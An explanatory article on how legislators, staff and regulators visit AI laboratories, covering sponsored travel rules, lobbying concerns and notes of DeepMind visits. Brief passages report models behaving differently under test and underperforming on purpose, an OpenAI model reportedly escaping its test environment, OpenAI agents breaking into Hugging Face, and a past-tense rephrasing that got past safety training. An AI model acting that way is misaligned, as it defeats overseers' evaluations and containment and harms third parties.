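# Visits by Legislators and Regulators to AI Laboratories

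## What a laboratory visit is, and how it differs from a hearing or an inspection

Legislators, their staff and regulators visit companies that build advanced AI systems to learn how the technology works and what the companies do to keep it safe. They are mostly interested in frontier AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. The host company consents to the visit and either sets the programme or agrees to it, but the law obliges a company to accept an inspection. In a hearing, the company comes to the lawmakers, who normally ask their questions in public.

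### The information gap

Legislators and regulators visit AI laboratories because the companies know far more about their systems than the people who write and enforce the rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, lists what developers know and outsiders mostly don't: which data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model performed on the company's own tests. Independent scientists can't close the gap by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027.

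Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that overseeing those systems would require information on how the company uses them, how they score on evaluations and what has gone wrong with them. It concedes that this need conflicts with legitimate confidentiality. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still argues for openness, partly because outsiders may catch weaknesses that the developer has overlooked.

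Companies have decent reasons to withhold information, such as protecting their intellectual property, their competitive position and the security of the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that withholding it can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data. An outsider who is refused information usually can't tell which reason applies. OpenAI itself accepts, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, that effective governance "requires visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving".

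Some of the gap has nothing to do with secrecy. Developers can't always predict what a new model will do, and often nobody can trace why a given input led to a given output. A visitor could hear everything a company knows and still have no solid assurance that the model is safe, because the company doesn't have it either. Some officials also lack background knowledge. An afternoon's demonstration can show a model's safeguards failing to a legislator who has never seen it happen, but a regulator who needs the incident log won't get it from a tour.

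### The forms of contact

A committee visit is the most formal kind of guided visit, though still fairly informal. In Britain, such visits are part of the work of select committees, groups of members of Parliament that investigate a subject and publish reports. UK Parliament's *Travel*, a page of its procedural guide, explains that most committees may "meet formally and travel informally" away from Westminster, usually to see people, places and activities that would be hard to bring there. UK Parliament's *Guidance for giving evidence to a House of Commons select committee* reserves the term "evidence" for what a committee formally receives, in writing or orally, and groups visits with surveys and meetings. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) likewise counts 67 written submissions and 12 oral witnesses, then mentions a trip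 to Google DeepMind separately, with a note in an annex. Committees can blur this distinction by taking oral evidence while travelling or by quoting from their discussions.

The Liaison Committee (2023), whose chair approves travel abroad, tells committees to ask before such a trip whether a written submission, a witness or a video call would be enough. That test seems sensible for domestic visits too.

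A staff trip takes aides instead of elected members. In the United States, an outside organisation may pay for the trip but must disclose it, which is called privately sponsored travel. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, described one such trip, to Austin. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* requires the sponsor to give each traveller a completed copy within ten days of their return. The form documents the travel, but there is no transcript of what anyone said. Universities also run programmes for staff, and hosts can plan them to the minute. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, printed a timetable for its August congressional boot camp that allots 55 minutes to the robotics centre.

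In a company briefing, company representatives go to the officials. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that in April 2026 the two companies briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff, in separate classified sessions, on new models with strong hacking abilities. Such meetings can convey a lot of information, and they can also be lobbying, sometimes at the same time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited congressional offices in June 2026, and Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* listed the Speaker of the House and the Senate minority leader among those he met. The headline of ARY News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* stated his purpose.

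At a public hearing, the committee chooses the subject and the questions. According to UK Parliament's *Select committee inquiries*, British hearings are normally public, and a transcript follows soon afterwards. Committees can compel most witnesses within the UK to attend and answer, though they normally begin with an informal request, writes Hannah White for the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* describes this power as weaker in practice than it sounds. In a session transcribed by UK Parliament, members of the Privileges Committee were still discussing how to enforce it. Committees of the US Congress can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to appear or to hand over documents.

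A regulator's technical visit is much like a committee visit, except that the visitors work for an agency that enforces rules and they come to talk to engineers. The company must consent to the visit. But it knows that an agency with inspection powers could return and use them, which might make the company more forthcoming or more guarded.

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model before its public release, and they don't need to visit the laboratory. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this work in the UK. The US Department of Commerce already tests models with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ARY News. An inspection is an examination by a public authority that the company can't lawfully refuse. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act start on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by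 the think tank BISI.

The table shows what is typical for each form, though practice varies. The row on regulators' technical visits is based more on the definition than on documented examples.

| Form of contact | Who sets the agenda | Power to compel attendance or answers | Public record | Usual length | Can visitors test anything themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee visit | Committee picks the subject; host agrees the programme | None | Optional: a published note, or quotations in a report | Hours at one site; UK overseas tours normally fit within five working days | Seldom; mostly talks and demonstrations |
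| Staff trip | Sponsor and hosts | None | Travel disclosure if an outside body pays for US House staff | One to several days | Seldom |
| Company briefing in the capital | Company and committee office together | None | Usually none; some briefings are classified | One meeting | Seldom; sometimes a live demonstration |
| Public hearing | Committee | Yes, with limits in practice | Yes, normally a transcript | One session of a few hours | No |
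| Regulator's technical visit | Regulator and company by agreement | None during the visit itself | At the agency's discretion | Hours to days | Only if the company agrees |
| Pre-deployment testing | Testers choose the tests, within the access they have | None where the scheme is voluntary | Uneven; some results appear in public | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Inspection | Public authority | Yes, as far as the law provides | Depends on the law and on any enforcement decision | As long as the legal power allows | Yes, if the law grants access to systems |

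Compulsion, a record and contact with the technology rarely come together. A hearing can compel testimony and produces a record, but it involves no contact with the technology. Testing involves plenty of contact, but Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, found that both technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the US government discloses about its part in releases. A guided visit involves neither compulsion nor testing, but visitors can talk at length with the people who do the work and hear things that a witness might not volunteer in front of cameras.

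### What each visitor can do with the knowledge

A legislator can introduce a bill, press for a hearing or, as a committee chair, open an investigation. Senators took several of these steps in one week of September 2026. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reported that Senator Josh Hawley had begun an investigation into how OpenAI's system came to hack Hugging Face, another AI company. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies see the information they would need to assess its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The incident and a researcher's public resignation seem to have prompted these actions, and the article mentions no visit. Visits are one of several sources of knowledge that a legislator can act on.

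Committee staff have no vote, but they draft bills, prepare questions for hearings and brief the members. In Britain they also help prepare the committee's report. The government is expected to respond to the report within 60 days, but the company that hosted the visit has no obligation to reply.

A regulator can demand documents, open a formal case or impose a penalty where a statute allows it. Without such a statute, an official who learns something alarming on a visit has about as much power to act as a legislator's aide. A government testing institute such as AISI can produce its own evidence and pass it to ministers and to the developer, which can then fix any fault before release, but AISI cannot block the release.

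### The safety practices a visitor might ask to see

Capability tests are tasks or questions that measure what a model can do, including harmful things such as helping with a cyberattack. Companies base release decisions partly on the results, which deserve some suspicion. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, and that in some experiments models have scored below their real ability. A visitor could reasonably ask how the company checks for this.

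In red teaming, people or automated systems deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This has an advantage over a fixed test because the attackers can adapt to the model. Some attacks are simple; researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The outcome depends heavily on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. A report that a red team found nothing is therefore of little use to a visitor who doesn't know how hard the team looked.

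Monitoring is the continuous, largely automated observation of models in use, which lets a company spot misuse and close the accounts behind it. Monitoring also matters before release. A letter of 10 August 2026 to the Speaker of the House (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that reportedly escaped its test environment through a previously unknown security flaw. The signatories wanted open hearings with the chief executives. A visitor to a laboratory might ask who would notice such an escape, and how quickly.

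Security here mainly means protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats theft by insiders and by outsiders as parts of the same problem, and calls openness about these protections a clear priority.

Incident records, which document cases where developing or using a system caused harm, are arguably the most valuable item on this list. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well any of these practices work in reality, which they attribute partly to the lack of incident reporting.

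A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks use if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company adds specified security and deployment controls. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and these differ considerably. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta does not release a model rated "high", while the chipmaker NVIDIA requires an independent committee to approve a model with the top score. Outsiders have no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. The frameworks are public, as are many of the "system cards" in which companies summarise their tests, so visitors can read them beforehand and spend the visit asking who made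 the last such decision and on what evidence.

### From 2016 to 2026

The Commons committee went to DeepMind on 6 June 2016. Governments met at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen developers pledged to publish safety frameworks. In January 2026 congressional staff toured an Amazon Web Services site in New York (Moore, 2026, *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*). In May three members of the House announced a two-day mission to the San Francisco Bay Area (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area*). News of the Austin staff trip followed in June.

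Soon after, in July, six House members from both parties introduced a bill to require security audits, in which an outsider checks a company against a stated standard. In September California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The Korea Times reported both in *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to propose embedded evaluators, independent assessors who would work inside a laboratory for an extended period with access to its staff, systems and records.

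## Who arranges and pays for visits

Legislators and their aides visit AI companies in four main ways: on a trip paid for by their own parliament, on one sponsored by an outside organisation, through a university course, or at the company's invitation. The organiser usually chooses the stops and speakers. Disclosure rules differ greatly among the four, which affects how much anyone can later find out about a visit.

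### Travel at public expense

British select committees travel on public money. The members agree on each visit, but trips abroad also need the approval of the Liaison Committee's chair. The House of Commons lists committee visits, with their purpose and cost, in its Sessional Returns. The stated purpose is often only a few words long, so it gives little indication of what the committee learned.

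American legislators can also use official funds, and sometimes they must. The House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022) forbids private funding for official business, including field hearings and general oversight. An aide may therefore accept a sponsor's ticket to learn how a laboratory works, but a committee that wants to investigate the laboratory must pay for the trip with official funds. The two kinds of trip are hard to distinguish in practice, since the aide could ask the same questions on either.

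House rules on private travel also don't cover trips that the House pays for. Those rules produce the hour-by-hour itineraries that are probably the best public record of staff visits to AI companies.

### The rules on sponsored travel

For a privately sponsored trip, the sponsor sends the invited House aide a form, an agenda and a list of everyone else it has invited from the House, with a reason for each. The aide submits these to the House Committee on Ethics at least 30 days before departure, and the aide's employing member certifies that the trip relates to the aide's duties. If the committee agrees, its chairman and senior minority member sign a letter of approval. Within 15 days of returning, the aide files all these documents for publication, along with the actual costs, any changes to the agenda and a list of those who confirmed. Wilful false statements on the forms can lead to prosecution.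 The Senate's ethics committee also requires a complete package 30 days ahead and approves trips in writing.

Registered lobbyists and lobbying firms cannot sponsor trips. A company or association that employs lobbyists can, but only for one calendar day of activities, with one night's lodging and sometimes a second. Other sponsors can sponsor trips of up to 96 hours within the continental United States. A sponsor's lobbyists may answer a request for the names of House staff interested in an issue, but they may not suggest guests unprompted, send invitations or set any part of the agenda. They also may not fly out with the group, although they may share its bus at the destination.

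These limits cover who plans a trip and who travels on it, but do little to control who talks to the visitors once they arrive.

Universities are exempt from the one-day limit even if they employ lobbyists, which is one reason they can run courses lasting several days. Nonprofits without lobbyists of their own are also exempt, but the House Committee on Ethics' *Travel Regulations* (2021) bar them from letting any federal lobbyist help plan the trip. Board members and volunteers who lobby for somebody else may help, unless they are registered to lobby on the subject of the trip. The committee still lists the 2021 regulations as in force.

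Another organisation that gives the sponsor money for a particular trip, or for congressional travel in general, normally becomes an "additional sponsor" and must complete its own form. Only a charity may contribute money without also helping to organise the trip. These rules don't seem to cover a donation to the sponsor's general budget, unless the donor knew it would support congressional travel. An outsider can't check whether the donor knew this without seeing the terms of the gift.

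*Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) reported on sponsored trips during the August recess that included tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. The ITI Institute, a tech industry nonprofit, paid for the 2026 Austin trip. Software.org, the foundation of the software trade group BSA, took staff from House and Senate committees and leadership offices to San Francisco for three days. Its account, *Connecting the Dots*, describes the central question as how to enable innovation and adoption while ensuring responsible development.

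### The Innovative Future Collective

The Innovative Future Collective (IFC) is a nonprofit founded in December 2024. Moore, who writes for the investigative news site Sludge, used travel disclosures to trace its trips for congressional aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. He also counted 12 current or recent corporate lobbyists among the 15 members of its advisory committee. At least six of the 12 lobbied for AI companies or their investors, including OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The count combines current and recent lobbyists, so it doesn't show how many were registered at the time of a particular trip.

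IFC's founders, Ashley Kennedy and Tonya Fulkerson, are fundraising consultants for Democratic politicians. Their clients include the Senate campaigns of Jacky Rosen and Haley Stevens, according to *Democrats' Fundraisers Are Also Running AI's Congressional Access Operation* (Shaw, 2026). The House's list of barred sponsors doesn't include campaign fundraisers. That looks like a gap, because an aide could find it awkward to turn down an invitation from someone who raises money for the aide's boss or the boss's party.

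IFC calls its trips educational and told Sludge in March 2026 that it does no advocacy. It says in its official filings that its purpose is to help Congress, the administration and the public understand AI and its uses across industries.

The filings allow a partial check on both accounts. For a trip to San Francisco in June 2025, the Clerk of the House's *House Invitee List* names 28 people. Twelve worked for Republican members of Congress and ten for Democrats, including aides to the Speaker and to the House minority leader. Two more were listed under House committees. The other four came from the executive branch, three of them from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. IFC said it invited each of them because their "Official Duties encompass AI topics". The list records only invitations, so some of the 28 may not have gone.

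On the Monday the group was to visit the drone company Zipline for two hours and then hear 45-minute talks by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and by Sam Altman at a start-up conference. The dinner speaker was Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, with 15 minutes for remarks and 30 for questions. Tuesday's schedule included two hours at Stanford's AI laboratory, two at a public hospital and 90 minutes at Anthropic's headquarters, before a dinner panel on defence. The Anthropic entry reads "Demonstration of AI technology" and lists no speaker or subject. The records show that the aides' dinners cost $62 a head on Monday and $95 on Tuesday, but they don't show whether anyone at Anthropic mentioned safety testing.

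Sludge called IFC's trips luxurious, which is a fair description of the San Francisco hotel but less so of the rest. IFC booked the Ritz-Carlton at $389 a night and attached a price comparison in which several hotels cost around $290. It rejected the cheaper ones as too small, lacking space for breakfast meetings, or in areas unsafe for walking. The flights were in economy class and cost $244 out and $229 back.

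Eight months later IFC took aides to Los Angeles. The trip cost $1,686 for each of three House travellers, according to the filing from the Clerk of the House (2026). One of the three was a counsel who worked on AI regulation for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The aides spent a single day visiting a drone manufacturer, Disney and Universal, then had sessions with the data company Snowflake and a virtual reality start-up. The trip only loosely fits Shaw's description of IFC's trips as built around briefings from company policy executives. The named presenters included Disney's chief legal officer, a film technology director and a field service representative. Snowflake sent its director of public sector sales engineering, whose job is presumably to sell to governments.

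IFC's San Francisco programme ran over two days, which the House wouldn't normally allow for a sponsor that employs lobbyists. The Ethics Committee approved it, so it evidently accepted that IFC employed none. The rules still allow IFC to have lobbyists as advisers, provided that none of those who lobby on AI helped to plan an AI trip. Sludge's reports and the itineraries don't show whether any of them did.

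IFC doesn't publish its donors, but Shaw found that Google and Amazon list it in their disclosures among the organisations they fund. The Los Angeles filing lists IFC as the only sponsor. The disclosures and the filing can both be accurate if the companies gave to IFC's general budget on terms that didn't mention congressional trips. The House's form would then correctly name IFC, which paid for the hotel, and leave out the companies that helped fund IFC.

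### University courses

Stanford HAI's latest boot camp for congressional staff ran from 10 to 12 August 2026. The programme, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), resembles a short university course more than a tour. In sessions that mostly last an hour, Stanford academics speak on data, chips, healthcare, education, energy, law, national security and AI agents. One session covers AI governance and another safe and robust systems. The description of the safety session is mainly about driverless cars and autonomous aircraft, so staff would have had to ask how a frontier laboratory decides to release a model.

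Companies had a prominent role, though a smaller one than on the IFC trips. Speakers on an hour-long panel about the policy implications of industry leadership included Matt Perault and the investor Sarah Guo. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke at the main dinner on "U.S.-led Innovation" alongside Fei-Fei Li and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, was one of two guests at the closing conversation.

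The 2025 course was similar. Its syllabus, in the Clerk of the House's *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025), lists Perault as head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz and as a member of the business panel, along with Google's global head of AI policy. OpenAI's chief financial officer spoke at the main dinner. The syllabus also lists a three-hour simulation of a National Security Council meeting.

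The academics have industry ties too, so a university host doesn't guarantee speakers without a stake in the result. Li runs an AI start-up, one speaker on safety works part-time at Google, and a speaker on chips advises the manufacturer TSMC as its chief scientist. Stanford HAI does disclose these ties in the speakers' biographies, and people with practical experience are often the best teachers.

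The public record contains less information about funding. The 2025 filing lists eight participants under the House's private travel rules, which means an outside source covered their costs. The 2026 programme acknowledges staff and speakers but lists no funder for the course. Even a complete travel filing would list only the trip's sponsors, and would normally omit companies that give to the institute or to the university generally.

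Other universities offer something similar. Senior congressional staff were invited to "The Future of AI", a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 31 March to 2 April 2026 (Clerk of the House, 2026). MIT paid about $1,200 per person for a staff trip in April 2025 (Clerk of the House, 2025).

Think tanks also arrange visits. In September 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) took Senate and House aides around Boston. The agenda in the Clerk of the House's *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025) is unusually explicit about policy. It lists "informal discussions about emerging federal policy issues" at the robot maker Boston Dynamics and, at the drug company Eli Lilly, a discussion of how federal policy affects drug development.

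The table compares four of these trips, going by the planned agendas.

| Trip | Organiser | Days with a programme | Frontier laboratory visited | Other company involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, June 2025 | IFC | 2 | Anthropic, 90 minutes | Visit to Zipline; talk by OpenAI's chief executive |
| Boston, September 2025 | ITIF | 2 | None | Visits to Amazon Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Teradyne, Vertex, Novartis and Eli Lilly |
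| Los Angeles, February 2026 | IFC | 1 | None | Visits to AeroVironment, Disney and Universal; sessions with Snowflake and BadVR |
| Stanford, August 2026 | Stanford HAI | 3 | None | Business panel; dinner with Nvidia's chief executive; talk with Alphabet's chairman |

Only one of the four trips included a visit to a frontier laboratory, and the 90 minutes there made up roughly an eighth of that programme, counting the working dinners. A staffer can therefore go on a well-documented "AI trip" without meeting anyone who trains a frontier model. Four trips are not a representative sample, however, and Sludge reports that IFC has also taken aides to Google and Meta.

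### Direct invitations and refusals

A company can also invite legislators directly. Under House rules, a developer that employs lobbyists could fly an aide out for a one-day event, within the limits above. If the aide instead takes a taxi to a company office in Washington, nobody has sponsored a trip, so there is no travel form to file.

In Britain, MPs must declare hospitality above a certain value in a public register. Hughes used the register in *Artificial intelligence, artificial support*, an article for the left-wing Morning Star, to identify six MPs who had attended an "AI parliamentary scheme" funded by Google. They spent a day and a night at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire, and the hospitality was worth £400 to £600. The scheme's stated aim was to help MPs scrutinise AI effectively, but Hughes regarded it as Google buying friends. The declared values don't show which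 description is more accurate, because a good seminar and a pleasant evening could cost the same.

With all these routes, the company decides whether to admit visitors. It can also decline hearings, at least until a committee uses its formal powers. In February 2025, two Commons committees invited Google and OpenAI to a joint session on AI and copyright. Both replied that they couldn't take part in public while a government consultation on the subject was open. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the session, said that the committees "chose not to press them" and that the public needed to understand how technology companies make such decisions (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

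The companies' reason was not very strong. The Startup Coalition, which represents about 4,000 young companies, was in the same position, but its deputy director came and answered questions anyway. She argued for letting developers train on copyrighted work without an opt-out for its owners. The committees therefore heard a case for permissive rules, but from an association that couldn't be expected to know how Google or OpenAI had gathered their data. The consultation closed later that month. In March the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to OpenAI (*Correspondence from Chair to OpenAI*, 2025). Members can get facts from a company by letter, but they can't immediately question an evasive answer.

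A company can also control a visit less obviously by choosing who speaks. It can send an engineer who knows how a test works, or a policy executive who knows what the company wants from the bill. Both may be honest, but visitors will learn different things from them. On sponsored trips, the organiser first chooses which companies to visit, and each company then chooses its speakers. Who gets to visit is a separate matter from how a host can influence visitors by showing them true but favourable information.

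### Capture and subsidy

Critics of these trips often worry about regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Capture can happen without bribery. Officials who hear mostly from one industry may adopt its view of which problems are urgent and which solutions are realistic, and may believe they reached that view on their own.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, proposes an explanation for why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. Older theories treated lobbying as an exchange of money for votes or as persuasion, which makes this pattern hard to explain. The paper argues that legislators have more goals than time, and that a lobbyist's research, political intelligence and labour help a friendly legislator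 get more done on a goal they share.

The model treats an office's time as a budget. Suppose an office has ten hours a week to divide between an AI bill and a housing bill, and each hour produces one unit of progress on either. If a company provides analysis and draft text that double the progress from each hour spent on the AI bill, the office could make up to 20 units of progress on AI, but still no more than ten on housing. It will probably get further with the AI bill, even though nobody in the office has changed their mind. An office that opposed the bill would have no use for the help, so the model predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their allies.

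A laboratory visit could easily be a subsidy of this kind. It gives a busy aide technical knowledge, examples and a contact for later questions. The theory also explains why limits on hotels and meals may miss much of the influence, since the valuable gift is the information. But a subsidy isn't capture in itself, because a trade union or a safety charity can help its allies in the same way. The danger comes when companies can afford to give far more of this help than anyone else, so that the bills they like move faster.

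The IFC filings don't show whether the theory is right. The invitation list includes aides from both parties, but legislators of either party can be allies on AI, and the stated reason for inviting the aides doesn't indicate their views. A proper test would compare the people IFC invited with uninvited aides who had similar duties. Hall and Deardorff's theory would gain support if the invited offices were already friendlier to the industry, while IFC's claim to be educational would be more credible if it had invited people regardless of their views.

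For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like in the United States, which companies were seeking influence and how. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, and about rules that favour some policy goals over others. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in ten and the management of information in nine. A dinner with a famous chief executive is perhaps closest to influence through the industry's social status, which seven experts mentioned.

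These numbers are counts of what experts brought up. They don't measure how often capture happens or how much any channel matters, and 17 people can't represent a whole field. The study helps identify what to look for, but it doesn't prove that a staff trip changed a bill.

People who move between government and laboratories raise a related worry. In September 2026 Onwurah wrote to the UK's AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Clifford had accepted what she called a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. In the letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs. The letter contains no evidence that Clifford misused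 either position, but one person in both jobs could influence a government's view of a laboratory far more than a short visit could.

### Would staying away help?

Defenders of visits reasonably reply that a legislator who refuses to enter a laboratory still needs information about it, and will get it second-hand from lobbyists, think tanks, journalists or former employees. These sources have interests too, and a legislator who hasn't visited will be less able to notice when one of them is wrong. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Onwurah wrote to the minister to ask what the government had discussed with developers about containing their systems. Any answer would be an official's summary of what the companies had told officials.

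Relying on outside groups for staff expertise can also raise concerns about conflicts of interest. The Horizon Institute, a nonprofit, places technology policy fellows in congressional offices. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows were working on policies in which their funders had an interest. Horizon replied that the programme pursues no particular policy goals and doesn't screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. An office that turned down both company trips and outside fellows would be more independent but probably less well informed.

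Even so, this reply is weaker for most sponsored trips, because the visitor still relies on an intermediary, who chose the companies and arranged the transport. It is strongest for a committee that chooses the laboratory itself, pays for its own trip and brings its own questions.

Public funding would make that easier at little cost. At the Los Angeles price, sending all 28 people on IFC's San Francisco list would have cost about $47,000. Public funding would also let a House committee treat the visit as oversight, which it can't do on a sponsor's money. But it doesn't guarantee admission. British committees already travel at public expense, and a company can still refuse them or offer them the standard tour. Legislatures would also have to accept some bad headlines about spending taxpayers' money on San Francisco hotels.

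The aides on IFC's trip were due to hear Hendrycks, a safety researcher, the evening before they saw Anthropic, so they could have arrived with his questions fresh in their minds. This sensible order counts against the view that IFC's programme was pure salesmanship, but the sponsor still picked the critic and set the length of his talk. A stronger version would have mixed hosts, with a university, a consumer group and a company each choosing part of the programme. It would also bring the outside expert to the laboratory to help judge the answers given there.

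Published itineraries have the longest record of any remedy, because the House already requires them. Without them, no one could have reconstructed IFC's trips in as much detail as Sludge did. But they describe logistics far better than content, and they appear only after the trip. The Ethics Committee approved the San Francisco trip three days before departure, and the filings became public only after the aides were home. The House could easily fix part of this by requiring the name and job of every speaker, the subject of each session and copies of any slides. Sponsors could also list their larger donors, whether or not the money was meant for travel. Companies might then say less to their guests, and filings about confidential security discussions would have to be limited to a short note that they took place.

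## What visitors are shown

Some British select committees print a note of a visit at the back of their report, which can record what the visitors saw and heard as well as where they went. Two such notes, on visits to DeepMind in June 2016 and September 2017, are still among the fullest official accounts of what an AI laboratory has shown legislators. DeepMind was then best known for programs that played games, and the chatbots and hacking models that worry legislators today didn't exist. But the notes are detailed enough to compare how the company presented its achievements with how it presented ethics and safety.

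### The Commons committee at DeepMind

Three members of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee visited DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London, in 2016: Victoria Borwick, Matt Warman and Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the committee at the time. The committee recorded that they toured the building, met the co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and heard an overview of the company's work. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, then joined them for questions. The visit fell between the inquiry's two days of public hearings, and none of the 12 witnesses at those hearings came from DeepMind. DeepMind sent a written submission, but members questioned the company only in private.

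The first topic in the note is the history of AI, told through chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by evaluating 200 million positions per second. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz won a tournament in Argentina, playing at a higher level than Deep Blue while searching fewer than 20,000 moves per second. It searched roughly a ten-thousandth as much, so much of the improvement presumably came from choosing better which moves to examine.

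DeepMind also showed a video of one of its own agents, a program that had learned to play classic Atari video games better than people do. Without being given a strategy, the agent tried moves, received points and became more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score, a method called reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 that March, also used this method. The members discussed how DeepMind had trained AlphaGo and how commentators at first took some of its moves for mistakes. They also heard that Lee had won every game since and that he credited the program with making his play more creative.

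The health entry describes an app to help hospital staff spot patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and manage their treatment. The entry also includes the fact that the app didn't use AI, so the visit wasn't pure advertising, whoever raised this.

The entries on AI history, AlphaGo and health run to about 290 words, while those on ethics and safety run to fewer than 70. The ethics entry includes an acknowledgement that AI would have significant implications and that ethics and safety must be paramount, along with DeepMind's statement that it was talking to other AI companies about standards. The safety entry is a single sentence that calls safety "incredibly important" and mentions "safe exploration" as one way to keep AI within defined limits.

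A program that learns by trial and error may try actions that could do damage outside a video game. A robot might drive into a wall to find out what happens, for example. Safe exploration means letting the program learn without taking such actions. A footnote cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The paper is dated 21 June, two weeks after the visit, so someone must have added the reference later, which suggests at least some interest in the subject.

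The type of detail in the note is more informative than word counts, because a long conversation can end up as one sentence if the note-taker finds it dull or hard to follow. A reader can check the match result, the chess figures and whether the app used AI, but the entries on ethics and safety contain almost nothing that can be checked. Their only factual claim about the company is that it was discussing standards with other companies, with no details of which standards or which companies.

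### The Lords committee at DeepMind

Fifteen months later, eight of the 13 members of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence visited DeepMind with their specialist adviser, Mateja Jamnik. They met Hassabis, Suleyman and Joe Ledsam, a clinical research scientist at DeepMind Health, and the company provided lunch. The official note of the visit is in an appendix to the committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018).

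This time DeepMind demonstrated a deep Q-network playing the arcade game Breakout, in which the player moves a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The program estimates how many points each possible move will eventually lead to, usually picks the move with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates as the real score comes in. Over hundreds of games, it learned to win more quickly than a human player. This works well as a demonstration because visitors can see the improvement without understanding the mathematics. The Commons members had seen the same line of work on video.

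The peers also heard about AlphaGo and DeepMind's aim of building a general-purpose learning machine that could adapt to any task. Most of the figures in the note come from applied projects. DeepMind's AI had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40% and improved the building's overall energy efficiency by 15%. The company was working with Moorfields Eye Hospital on faster triage for patients with serious eye conditions, and cleaning and labelling the data had taken a year. The Royal Free Hospital was using the kidney app. The Lords note doesn't mention that the app worked without AI, so a reader who had missed the Commons report could easily mistake it for an AI product.

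For the question and answer session, the note lists subjects instead of questions and often leaves out who was speaking. One subject was "blackboxing", the difficulty of tracing how a system reaches its output. Another was whether a kite mark, a label for products that meet an agreed standard, might be a first step towards regulation led by the industry. The most political line in the note is also unattributed: "It was a concern that the technology would be prematurely regulated". The sentences just before it describe DeepMind's plans and expectations, so the company presumably raised the concern, which would amount to mild lobbying. But it could also have come from one of the peers.

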